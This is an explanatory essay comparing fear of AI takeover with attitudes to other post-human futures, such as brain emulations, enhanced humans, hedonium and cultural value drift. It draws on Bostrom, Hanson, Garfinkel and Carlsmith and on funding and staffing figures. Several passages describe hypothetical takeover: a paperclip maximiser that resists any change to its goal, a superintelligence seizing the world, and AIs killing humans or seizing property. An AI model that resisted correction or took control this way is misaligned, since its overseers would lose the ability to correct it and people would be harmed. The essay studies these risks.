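# AI existential risk and other post-human futures: do the same worries apply, and which should come first?

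## What is being compared, and what is the complaint?

A post-human future is one whose dominant minds are no longer humans as we know them. Those minds might be biological, digital or a mixture, and they might descend from people or from machines. Writers on the long-term future treat some of these prospects as dangers and others as hopes. The best-known danger is an AI takeover, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. The hopes include copies of human minds running on computers, people with redesigned brains and bodies, and minds made to be happy. Many people fear an AI takeover and hope for the other futures, although humans as we know them would disappear or become a minority in all of them.

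A writer who posts as Lila objected to that combination in *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good. Lila observed that some of them think post-human futures would be very good, and that a few want to work towards them. Critics usually answer that such futures could contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Lila raised a different possibility, that post-humans might have no moral value, positive or negative.

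Lila wrote that competition would push any post-humans to become "less like humans and more like paperclippers", and that some technological steps would be irreversible, so a society that disliked where it was heading could not turn back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, seemed to Lila to share these concerns about AI but not about the futures that people like. Lila did not object to modest human enhancement, but thought that the restrictions some researchers propose for AI might suit other technologies too, and wanted people at the very least to stop promoting the creation of post-humans.

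Lila offered no model or historical case to show that the selective pressure exists, so the complaint is better read as a challenge than as a finding. One commenter replied on MIRI's behalf that if humans can set up a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making power at the top) that shares their values, it will guard them against every kind of bad future, so work on AI is also work on the other futures. Lila answered that people want to put the wrong values into such a singleton, and preferred an AI that protects humanity from other AIs and otherwise holds "until future orders". The commenter thought this limited instruction might be harder to specify than the right values, but conceded that if nobody can build the singleton, "we will have to think of other solutions".

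### Paperclippers and wireheaders

The paperclippers of the title come from a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team of programmers could create one by making a mistake in its goal system. It would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories and resist any attempt to change its goal.

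Such a machine need not hate anyone. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a website that hosts much of the debate on AI risk, describes humans dying as a side effect when the machine consumes the resources they need. Paperclips are the example because they carry so little emotional charge, and people who use the term rarely mean literal paperclips. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, extends the term to any AI with a goal that "isn't very near the exact direction of human preference". Even a goal that sounds kind can qualify. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and ends up covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

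Wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on a mind's reward system, is close to that last case. Brian Tomasik (2014) describes it as faking one's own reward signals and says that evolution works against it. If he is right, a population of wireheaders that faced competition would probably be displaced by rivals with more interest in the outside world, and those rivals need not be any more human.

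The post's title joins two quite different routes to a worthless future. Bostrom's paperclipper is a single agent with a design fault, and it never changes. Bostrom argued that an agent with a clear top goal has a reason to keep it, because changing it would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. He added that this reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal. Lila's post-humans, by contrast, are many and change over time, and the traits that compete best spread among them. This can happen without any programmer making a mistake, and a method for giving an AI the right goal would not by itself prevent it.

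### The futures under comparison

The feared outcome is an AI takeover. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a region ten thousand light years in radius where shells around every star harvest its energy "and nobody and nothing is happy about this"; the region may contain nothing conscious.

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. It would start with the person's memories and personality, and so presumably with their values. As Bostrom pointed out, copying an emulation costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. Emulations could therefore soon outnumber biological people.

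Enhanced humans keep more of the original body, but genetic modification, drugs, implants or other technology raise their abilities or change their traits. Some changes might affect only health or memory, while others could affect mood and motivation, which are much closer to a person's values.

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It is the idea behind wireheading applied to planets and stars, perhaps with no persons left. People disagree sharply about whether it would be worth having.

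Some people would deliberately hand the future over to machines. An AI successor is an AI, or a society of AIs, that replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and successionism is the view that this replacement would be good or at least acceptable. The machines might be much the same as in a takeover, except that some humans would have chosen them, perhaps with care.

The comparison should include ordinary cultural change as a baseline, even though it doesn't require a new kind of mind. A commenter under Lila's post wondered whether *Homo erectus*, or even the first farmers, would have found our values and projects worthy. If human values would change beyond recognition anyway, a post-human future that changes them does less damage than it seems to.

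### What an existential risk threatens

People who work to prevent an AI takeover usually class it as an existential risk. Bostrom defined the term in 2002, alongside a list of such risks, and refined the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). Under the refined definition, an existential risk threatens to cause either the early end of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". By "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

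Bostrom deliberately left *Homo sapiens* out of the definition, which is about protecting a good future and leaves open who will live in it. He sees no reason to suppose that the boundary of a biological species matches the boundary of what is worth valuing. In his view, if people altered themselves until they could no longer breed with present-day humans, that need not be a catastrophe, and it might be very desirable, depending on what they became. He adds that permanently preventing that kind of change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

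A post-human future can therefore count as a success or as a catastrophe. Bostrom sorts the catastrophes into four classes, using "technological maturity" for the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much control over nature as anyone could achieve:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
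- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, at least in principle, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a value judgement. Most of the bad post-human futures are flawed realisations. Bostrom's example is a world where machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. Another is a world with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient, which is more or less what critics say about hedonium. The paperclip maximiser probably belongs here too, since Bostrom counts a civilisation of superintelligent machines as technologically mature. This gives Lila some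 support, because the standard framework for AI takeover puts the future that people fear in the same class as the bad versions of the futures they like.

The framework also gets its largest numbers from post-human minds. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience if most future minds run on computers. Someone who thinks that emulations have no value must divide the larger figure by 10²⁰, and Lila reported that the case for reducing existential risk now felt "less overwhelming". This may concede less than it seems to, because Bostrom also estimates 10¹⁶ human lives if people never leave the Earth or become software, and he thinks that even this is enough to make existential risk a dominant concern.

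A commenter responded to Lila's doubts by arguing that if many post-human futures are worth little, we should work for a valuable one rather than care less about existential risk. William MacAskill has since built a research programme on a similar idea in *Better Futures* (2025). He argues that avoiding extinction and AI takeover is not enough, because a future in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible.

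### Drift, lock-in and loss

People who object to a post-human future may have any of three worries, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to another.

Value drift is a change in the values that guide a society or a mind, through processes that those who held the earlier values would not endorse. Suppose emulations compete for work, and those that care least about friendship earn the most and pay for the most copies of themselves. After enough rounds, friendship becomes rare, though nobody decided against it. Bostrom lists a similar process, economic and evolutionary competition among machine intelligences, as one that could degrade humanity's prospects.

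Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become so fixed that later generations cannot change them. Bostrom's example is a global regime that blocks further technological change and uses constant surveillance and chemical control of the brain to make its own overthrow impossible. An AI that maximizes paperclips and protects that goal from change is an extreme case.

With drift, values change when they should have held. Lock-in is the opposite failure, so measures against one can make the other more likely. In his paper, Bostrom suggests that without a singleton, rivalry between factions might wear down a civilisation that had started well. But he also warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would create a serious risk of permanent repression.

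Loss of human values is any outcome in which the future contains little of what humans value, whatever process led to it. The world of unconscious machines is one example. It could come about through drift, if consciousness uses up computing power and minds without it win the competition, or through lock-in, if a single AI with no interest in consciousness takes control and keeps it.

Neither drift nor lock-in has to end in loss. Values might drift towards something better than ours, and a society might lock in good ones. Lila's point about irreversible leaps differs from both. A technology that nobody can withdraw does not fix anyone's values, but it can start a drift that nobody can reverse.

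### Better or worse by what standard?

To call any of this a loss, one needs a standard, and people who argue about post-human futures use at least three.

The simplest standard is what people value now. Lila relies on it, and also holds that experiences matter to the extent that they resemble human ones. A commenter imagined aliens who saw no worth in human experiences because their own were different, and called this a mistake. Lila answered that the aliens would merely disagree with us and that nobody could show them to be objectively wrong. Present values are fairly easy to consult, but by the same rule the first farmers could have condemned the modern world, including the parts of it they might have come to admire.

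Another standard is what people would value after reflection. Bostrom proposed that a superintelligence could estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. This standard leaves room for moral progress and guards against what he called a "false utopia", a state that looks desirable to us today but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. It works only if the reflection is sound, which Wei Dai doubts in *Wei Dai's Shortform*. Dai fears that AIs may be much better at persuasion than at correct philosophical reasoning, and able to convince people of almost anything. The values people reached "after reflection" would then be another product of drift.

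The remaining standard is what is good impartially, with no special weight for humans or for anyone alive today. Bostrom's large numbers depend on a version of this standard in which a life of a given length and quality counts the same whenever it occurs. The impartial standard can conflict with human interests. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on what humans and digital minds might owe each other, considers minds that benefit far more than humans do from each unit of resources. Such minds could make the world better by this standard while taking over humans' claims to scarce resources. The standard is also hard to apply while nobody knows which minds count. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing an interview on consciousness and welfare, warn that we could be badly mistaken about what makes an AI matter morally, and that because AIs may become so numerous, this could be among the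 largest moral errors in history.

Many disputes in this subject are about which standard to use, even when they look like disputes about what will happen. For example, enhanced humans might no longer fall in love but have some richer feeling instead. By our present values, they would have lost something important. After reflection, we might or might not approve of the exchange, and from an impartial standpoint it could be a clear gain. Two people using different standards could agree on every detail of how these descendants would live and still disagree about whether to prevent this future.

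People disagree much less about paperclips. A universe full of them, with nothing conscious in it, fails all three standards, which may be partly why AI takeover worries people who agree on little else. (One commenter did tell Lila that paperclippers would matter if they could feel happiness and suffering.) The futures that people look forward to can each meet at least one standard, as their supporters describe them. That would be a fair reason to fear them less, provided they still did so under the competition that Lila predicts.

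## How much attention does each future get?

Alongside its moral claim, Lila's post makes the factual claim that people who fear AI do not worry in the same way about other routes to a post-human world. That was less true when the field began. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways humanity could lose its future, including some futures that people now look forward to.

### Bostrom's catalogue

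Bostrom sorted the risks into four groups: "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humans survive but never become post-human), "shrieks" (a post-human world that falls far short of what was possible) and "whimpers" (a post-human civilisation that gradually loses almost everything we value). These roughly match the classes he used in 2012. Within each group he tried to put the more likely risks first, but he meant the order as a basis for discussion more than as a firm claim.

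Badly programmed superintelligence appears twice. It is fourth among the bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. It is also second among the shrieks, where the machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

The first shriek Bostrom lists is a takeover by an upload (another word for an emulation). In this scenario, uploading arrives before human-level AI. Once a mind runs on a computer, it is easy to speed up and expand, and each improved version may be better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one former human becomes vastly more intelligent than everyone else and can stop others from uploading. The future then reflects the preferences of "one particular egoistical upload". Going by his ordering, Bostrom thought this at least as likely as the shriek in which a flawed AI takes over.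 He wrote that the shrieks appeared to have "substantial probability" and belonged in strategic planning.

The first whimper is the erosion of our core values by evolution, which is very close to Lila's argument. Bostrom called it "a weighty concern" for long-term strategy. The erosion might take a long time, but he thought choices made soon could determine whether it happens, because this kind of competition may be impossible to stop once it starts.

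So two of the rival worries were in the catalogue from the beginning, with high rankings, but enhanced humans and a universe built for pleasure have no entries of their own. Genetic engineering appears both as a source of deadly viruses and as a way for parents to choose cleverer and healthier children. The whole category of crunches treats a failure to become post-human as a disaster, so the catalogue already contains the mixture of fear and hope that Lila finds suspicious.

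Some of the loss of interest since then is justified, because the upload takeover depends on uploads coming first, and AI is now far ahead. That doesn't explain the loss of interest in the erosion of values, which doesn't depend on which technology comes first. Bostrom suggested another reason for uneven attention, which he called good-story bias, where people overrate the scenarios that would make a good film. His example of a poor film was sudden extinction, in contrast to heroic battles against robots, but a slow change in what people care about would make a poor film too.

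### Hanson's complaint

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, the economist Robin Hanson, a prominent sceptic, said that far too large a fraction of the people who think seriously about the future were focused on AI risk. The number of researchers bothered him less. He said a dozen could be fine, and one might justify a hundred if their work also advanced subjects such as decision theory. He was more worried about "the percentage of altruistic mind space", meaning the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future in their spare time, many of whom had settled on a scenario they could do little about. Hanson had a rival scenario to promote, the society of emulations described in his book *The Age of Em*.

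Hanson proposed listing the scenarios and studying each roughly in proportion to its probability. Once people understand a scenario well enough to say how extreme its consequences are and how much early action could change them, he would shift some effort towards the extreme scenarios. He wanted this adjustment to stay modest because it multiplies several very uncertain quantities.

Suppose an AI takeover has a probability of 10% and a world dominated by emulations 2% (both numbers are invented). Hanson would start with five people studying the first for every one studying the second. To justify a ratio of fifty to one, someone would have to argue that the AI scenario is ten times worse, ten times easier to influence, or some mixture of the two. Nobody can make that argument well without having studied the emulation scenario. This seems to me the strongest part of his complaint, since it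 describes how a subject can keep getting little attention simply because few people have studied it so far.

Hanson's probabilities have held up much less well than his rule. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and compared early work on its dangers to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. Progress since then has been far faster than he expected, so by his own rule AI risk now deserves a much larger share of attention than he would have given it in 2019. He also doubted that AI threatens human values much more than ordinary change does, and that argument doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

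### People and money in AI safety

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations concerned with AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These estimates cover staff at particular organisations, so they leave out many academics who do similar work under another name. They also include some people at broad institutes who spend much of their time on other things. The true number is probably higher.

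*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most recent overview of AI safety funding. It is published by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and was last updated on 1 November. The amounts listed for 2025 add up to about $570 million, including $409 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion.

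The 2026 total is a rough estimate. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and many entries are guesses. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation, listed at $250 million, had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. But even if the true total were a third lower, spending would still have doubled in a year. More money may follow, though Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave depends on AI companies listing on the stock market.

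All this is still small compared with the effort to build AI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimates very roughly that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and calls the companies' investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to their spending on more powerful systems.

### Brain emulation

Far fewer people are trying to build brain emulations than AI. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Their shorter summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), puts everyone focused specifically on emulation in "a single workshop room", which sounds like far fewer than 500.

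The same summary gives average worldwide funding for basic neuroscience over the past twenty years as about $0.5 billion a year. This is close to the $570 million for AI safety, but it doesn't show that the two subjects get equal attention. The neuroscience money is split among many small academic grants, and most of the scientists who receive it are presumably not working on brain emulation. It also pays for learning how brains work, which is a step towards building emulations, while AI safety money is supposed to pay for preventing harm.

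We found very little work specifically on the dangers of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues state that their report of more than 200 pages does not examine ethical and social questions, consciousness or whether a person's personality would survive. That is a reasonable limit for a technical document, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a strategy essay, also sets aside the moral status of emulations and any additional downsides the technology might have during or after the transition.

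Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, is an exception. One of its three main research projects is an ethics framework, which it began after seeing how often people considered the ethics of AI only once the technology was in use. The framework covers researchers' duties, patients' access and consent, possible outcomes, and the wider effects on society. Those wider effects could include competition between millions of copies, but much of the framework is about medicine.

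Work on building a technology can overlap with work on making the future safer. Some people want emulations because a machine with a human-like architecture might be easier to align with human values. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this was his main reason for studying emulation, and that he is now less certain of it because AI is developing so quickly. Someone who accepts the original argument could count part of the spending on emulation as AI safety.

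### Digital minds, enhancement and long-run values

Research on the moral status of digital minds asks whether AI systems or emulations could matter for their own sake. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, wrote in *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* that it knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" working on the most important questions in early 2024, and of little dedicated funding.

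That figure is old, and the field has grown. *Digital Minds in 2025* notes that Anthropic planned to take on research fellows in model welfare, and that Good Ventures, which provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, appeared open to funding the subject. It also notes that the Astera Institute planned to spend more than $600 million over a decade on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. This is neuroscience with a different main purpose, but if even a small part of it clarifies which minds are conscious, it could outweigh everything the dedicated groups spend. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026) describes "growing momentum" early this year and lists several conferences.

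Growth in this field would address only part of Lila's complaint. Most of the work is about how humans should treat digital minds, and we could settle that question without learning whether a society of such minds would keep caring about friendship or art.

Attention to human enhancement is harder to measure, since much of the relevant research is ordinary medicine. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows a fairly direct comparison, because its remit, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, covers every future considered here. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), it allocated $34.33 million that year, of which about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. The remaining roughly $3 million went to everything else, including longevity, fertility, forecasting and mathematics.

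In 2026 the fund added a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Manifund puts it at $2–4 million, compared with $63 million for the main round, which went mostly to reducing existential risk from AI. The fund had not announced the new round's recipients by the start of November. Judging by its title, the round is meant to promote enhancement, so it may add nothing to the study of where enhancement could lead.

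I don't know of a good total for research on long-run values. The 2025 staff estimates for AI safety include about eight people at Forethought, where MacAskill works, and two at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. Philosophers, historians and psychologists also study how values change, mostly without connecting their work to post-human futures.

Those ten people are among the 1,100, so the categories in this comparison overlap. Some of the money labelled "AI safety" also goes to neighbouring subjects. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, includes the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September with €50 million, covers the gradual effects of AI on human development and social behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, pays for videos and other media about what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace",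 which is relevant to AI successors as well as to accidental takeover. The gap between AI risk and the other futures is therefore somewhat narrower than it appears from the budgets, but a lot of spending would have to be reclassified to close it.

### What do people expect, and what do they want?

Budgets reflect the views of a few rich donors. Surveys could show whether other people see the futures differently, but the survey results on digital minds are mostly forecasts. Parrack reports in *Digital Minds*, a reading guide updated in May 2026, that most surveyed experts see at least a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience could emerge by 2050, while the public is broadly uncertain.

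The expert figure comes from Caviola's 2025 survey of 67 people working in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. *Digital Minds* highlights a more startling result from the top quarter of forecasters, whose median view was that digital minds could match the capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. If that is even roughly right, a few dozen researchers is a very small number. But the survey was small too, and people who study digital minds are probably more inclined than most to think them possible.

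The results of such surveys depend heavily on wording. Hanson pointed out in his interview that researchers asked about AI timelines put the loss of most people's jobs about twice as far away as the arrival of computers that can do almost everything, though the two events should come fairly close together. If experts are this inconsistent about jobs, it would be unwise to rely heavily on one question about machine consciousness. A forecast also doesn't show whether the forecaster would welcome the result.

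*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about values. It used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The disagreements between opposing arguments came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. On AI companionship, by contrast, people disagreed much more about what is valuable and what counts as a real human connection.

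This is one podcast, not a sample of the public, but it suggests one reason why AI takeover attracts so much organised effort: people who disagree about much else can agree that they don't want it, even while they argue about whether it will happen. Uploading and enhancement may be more like companionship, where the two sides could accept the same forecast and still want different things. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. A debate like this could go on for years without anyone explaining why they would welcome one kind of successor and not another.

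### Neglected, premature or unneeded

There is clearly a large difference in attention. Whether it amounts to neglect depends on what more people could usefully do now.

The case that it is too early is fairly strong for emulation. Schons expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within a few years. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture half of its roughly 300 neurons for a few minutes. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but they had to guess at the wiring from a coarse scan, and the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed. Hanson's remark about the year 1000 could apply to emulations too, including his own scenario. He did allow that some people should always be asking whether it is time to work on a problem.

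Decades could also turn out to be an overestimate. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that having people check a map of the mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, and that the whole map might take 17 years. Schons now sees a way to make the whole map in about five years for $100 million, partly because an AI tool can do much of the checking. If AI keeps speeding up neuroscience, a large number of emulations may soon follow the first convincing one. And Bostrom argued for starting early on the erosion of values because it might be impossible to stop later, which would hold even if the erosion took centuries.

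Work on the other futures might also be unneeded. If the commenter who answered Lila on MIRI's behalf was right about the singleton, a separate field for each future would mostly duplicate effort. A more modest version of the argument is that advanced AI will probably arrive first and change the conditions under which people develop everything else, so detailed plans made now would be out of date. This is more plausible, but it is a reason to postpone only the plans for particular technologies, not the question of which changes in values would be losses. People will have to answer that question before they can tell an AI what to protect.

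These numbers don't measure enthusiasm, which bothered Lila most. A few hundred people are building emulations, and hardly anyone is studying what a society of emulations would come to value. That imbalance is a small problem while the technology is far off, but it becomes a larger one if people have already decided that the result will be good.

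## Would human values last without AI?

Even if nobody ever built an AI or copied a brain, children would still grow up to want different things from their parents. Hanson thinks this process could produce descendants whose values are as foreign to us as those of any machine. In his view, the fear of AI is mostly a fear of the future in general, which chatbots have suddenly made vivid. If he is right, people who object to AI because it would not share human values are using a standard that their own descendants would also fail.

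### Three assumptions

Hanson's argument rests on three assumptions. First, humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail. Second, cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years, at rates that roughly follow the pace of technological and economic change. Third, that pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very unlike ours. In AI safety terms, they will be "unaligned" with us even if no AI is involved.

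If the world changed at fifty times today's pace, someone with fifty years left to live would see 2,500 years' worth of change at the current rate. That is far more than has happened since classical Greece, because the world changed much more slowly for most of that time.

History offers some support for Hanson's figure of fifty. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases several recorded conversations in which Hanson gives rough doubling times for the world economy: a quarter of a million years around 20,000 years ago, 1,000 years until a few centuries ago, and about 15 years now. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another fiftyfold rise would be smaller than either and would make the economy double every three or four months. But two jumps are weak evidence of a pattern, and they are little help in predicting when a third would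 come.

Culture follows economic growth less closely than a count of doublings implies. The economy doubles ten times in 150 years at the present rate, but took 10,000 years to do so at the farmers' rate. If culture followed growth strictly, 150 years at today's pace would change values as much as 10,000 years of farming did. That is hard to believe about parents' love for their children, though perhaps not about attitudes to sex or obedience.

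Hanson also says past changes in values look like a random walk, with no obvious limit. The typical distance covered by a random walk grows only with the square root of the number of steps, because many of the steps cancel out. With fifty times as many steps in a decade, values would move about seven times as far as they do in a decade now. If competition pushes values steadily in one direction, the steps don't cancel and the distance grows fiftyfold. Hanson believes both processes operate, so the increase is probably somewhere between sevenfold and fiftyfold.

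Competition can change a society's values without changing anyone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who care only about expansion own 1% of the world's wealth, and that their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. They would own half the world's wealth after about 230 years, or in less than five years if everything happened fifty times faster. Hanson therefore doesn't think protecting the values of individual minds would be enough to prevent drift. He grants that engineers might build AIs whose values sit in a small, separate part of the system, with backup copies, but the values of a world of such AIs would still drift as some of them gained influence over others.

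### Where would the speed come from?

The third assumption is the weakest if the future contains no AI. Hanson expects people will build machines within a few centuries that can outcompete humans at almost every job, and he thinks this alone could cause a jump in growth as large as the biggest in history. Emulations might do the same. Without either, it is unclear what would make the economy grow fifty times faster.

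Hanson's later work makes this question harder to answer. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that innovation stops if population declines, a claim he takes from standard models of economic growth. He thinks the current fall in fertility is leading to this outcome. A world with fewer people, no AI and almost no innovation would not go through 500 years' worth of change in a decade.

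A future without AI may never happen. In Lantz's paraphrase, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it hard to imagine a civilisation whose technology keeps advancing without ever moving towards AI. Enforcing a ban on AI might require a totalitarian regime, which would make it hard to separate the effects of having no AI from the effects of the regime.

The argument is more convincing for a world where AI arrives and behaves well. Machines that do exactly what their owners ask could still speed up the economy fiftyfold, and human cultures would have to adapt to what they made possible. Even if researchers solved the alignment problem, in the sense of getting each AI to serve its users faithfully, the users' grandchildren might want things the users would find appalling.

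### Why fear machines more?

Hanson made an early version of the argument in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, replying to a chapter on AI risk by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He replaced "AI" with "descendant" in their warning that an AI might destroy what humans value, and thought the warning worked just as well. The important point, he wrote, is that our descendants could have more capacity than we do and different values, which parents have worried about since ancient times.

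Hanson admits some differences between ordinary change and the best-known AI disaster, in which one system rapidly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. The new minds are made with metal and mathematics, though he doubts that this can matter much. The change is also far faster, which he finds implausible. And because a single AI takes over, instead of a whole world changing together, the older minds are less likely to keep their property rights. In the slower version, people might at least retire to the margins of society and live off their investments, though Hanson doesn't promise even that if the new world changes as much in a decade as ours would in a thousand years.

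Most people who responded to Hanson's blog post still feared unaligned AI far more than unaligned humans, because they assumed that the humans would share much more of what we value. He gave no figures, and reported that they couldn't explain much about why they assumed this. People are often right about things they cannot explain. But Hanson fairly concluded that anyone who relies on this assumption must believe that human descendants, after an equal amount of cultural change, would be far less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them.

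Hanson (2025) returned to the point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he summarises the book's argument, you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it was trained or evolved. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Likewise, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to any descendants whom selection or training has changed. It would therefore oblige us to prevent every large future population that differs from us.

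Some people answered that AI would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. Hanson thinks that human culture can also change quickly and makes people quite pliable, and he doesn't see why clock time should matter more than the number of events a mind lives through. He also doubts several steps in the original argument. He suspects that joy is common among possible minds, that training is some evidence of later behaviour, and that people might keep correcting AIs for a long time.

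Hanson's objection works against the simplest version of the argument, but people who worry about AI have a further reason to. We know how humans turn out after many kinds of upbringing, because thousands of cultures have raised children in their own ways, and nobody has a comparable record for minds much more capable than ours. Hanson's doubts also give us less reason to despair about our descendants, whether human or AI, if joy is common and upbringing predicts something about how a mind turns out.

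Falk Lieder, a reader of the 2025 post, thought the taste for ice cream was predictable, since evolution gives animals crude detectors for useful things, and similar new stimuli will set them off. Erich Grunewald, another reader, answered that this might explain ice cream but not poetry, chess or monasticism. Grunewald meant to show that the wants of a new mind could be dangerously hard to foresee. His examples also show that a value can be a complete surprise and still be one most of us are glad to have.

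### Is there a human core?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives an explanation that Hanson's respondents couldn't. He thinks human biology creates very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard limits, and that AI systems need not share those biases. AI is therefore a natural concern for anyone worried about future agents with very different and bad values.

Garfinkel agrees with Hanson on much else, including that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and stricter social hierarchies should follow. He dislikes the complaint that AI would make humanity "lose control of its future", because humanity never had much control. He thinks AI might well produce a world that is worse by our values than the farming world was by hunter-gatherers' values. But a worse outcome wouldn't necessarily mean that we had less freedom to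 choose it.

In his account, changes in technology and economics caused most of this, and values largely followed. People did not take up farming because they had become less egalitarian or more favourable to slavery. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. He thinks that without further technological development, human values would certainly not drift arbitrarily far.

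Another participant in that discussion pointed out that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in China, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Technology doesn't obviously explain this difference, which matters a great deal because factory farming may be one of the larger sources of suffering that humans cause. Garfinkel accepted the example and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He still thought technology matters more over very long periods, because it affects which kinds of society survive, but he allowed that random drift could become more important if selection weakened.

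This changes Hanson's argument more than it refutes it. Hanson agrees that circumstances select values. He thinks that farming turned "forager values" into "farmer values", such as obedience and respect for hierarchy, and that wealth is now letting people go part of the way back. He says we behave like extreme farmers at work and like foragers at home, with more travel, art, promiscuity and democracy. But if values drifted at random, they would have no particular tendency to return to where they started. If people drift back towards forager habits whenever they can afford to, something is pulling them, and inherited human nature is the obvious candidate.

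Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggested to Hanson that varied human values share a core, such as caring about happy experiences. He answered that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. They may have praised it less, but they presumably still enjoyed food and company and disliked pain. Anthropology shows that humans can admire an enormous range of things, but all of its evidence comes from one species, so it can't show that human values have no limits.

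Human nature will shape our descendants' values only as long as it lasts. Hanson expects genetic engineering to widen the range of human values, and emulations might widen it further if people edited them directly. Garfinkel's answer is therefore a reason to fear AI more than ordinary descendants, but not obviously more than heavily redesigned ones.

### Changing people and killing them

Hanson calls the extra fear of AI "othering". In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay for Quillette, he compares it with the long history of groups singling out other groups for suspicion and domination. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that some differences justify fear. For example, if Bob likes murder and you don't, you may reasonably worry when he becomes powerful.

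Carlsmith separates two fears that Hanson tends to treat together. One is that AIs will murder humans, overthrow governments and seize property. The other is that they will fill the future with things of almost no value. Drift in human values is relevant to the second fear but has very little to do with the first. A reader of Hanson's original post noticed that the death of all humans was not clearly among the differences he listed.

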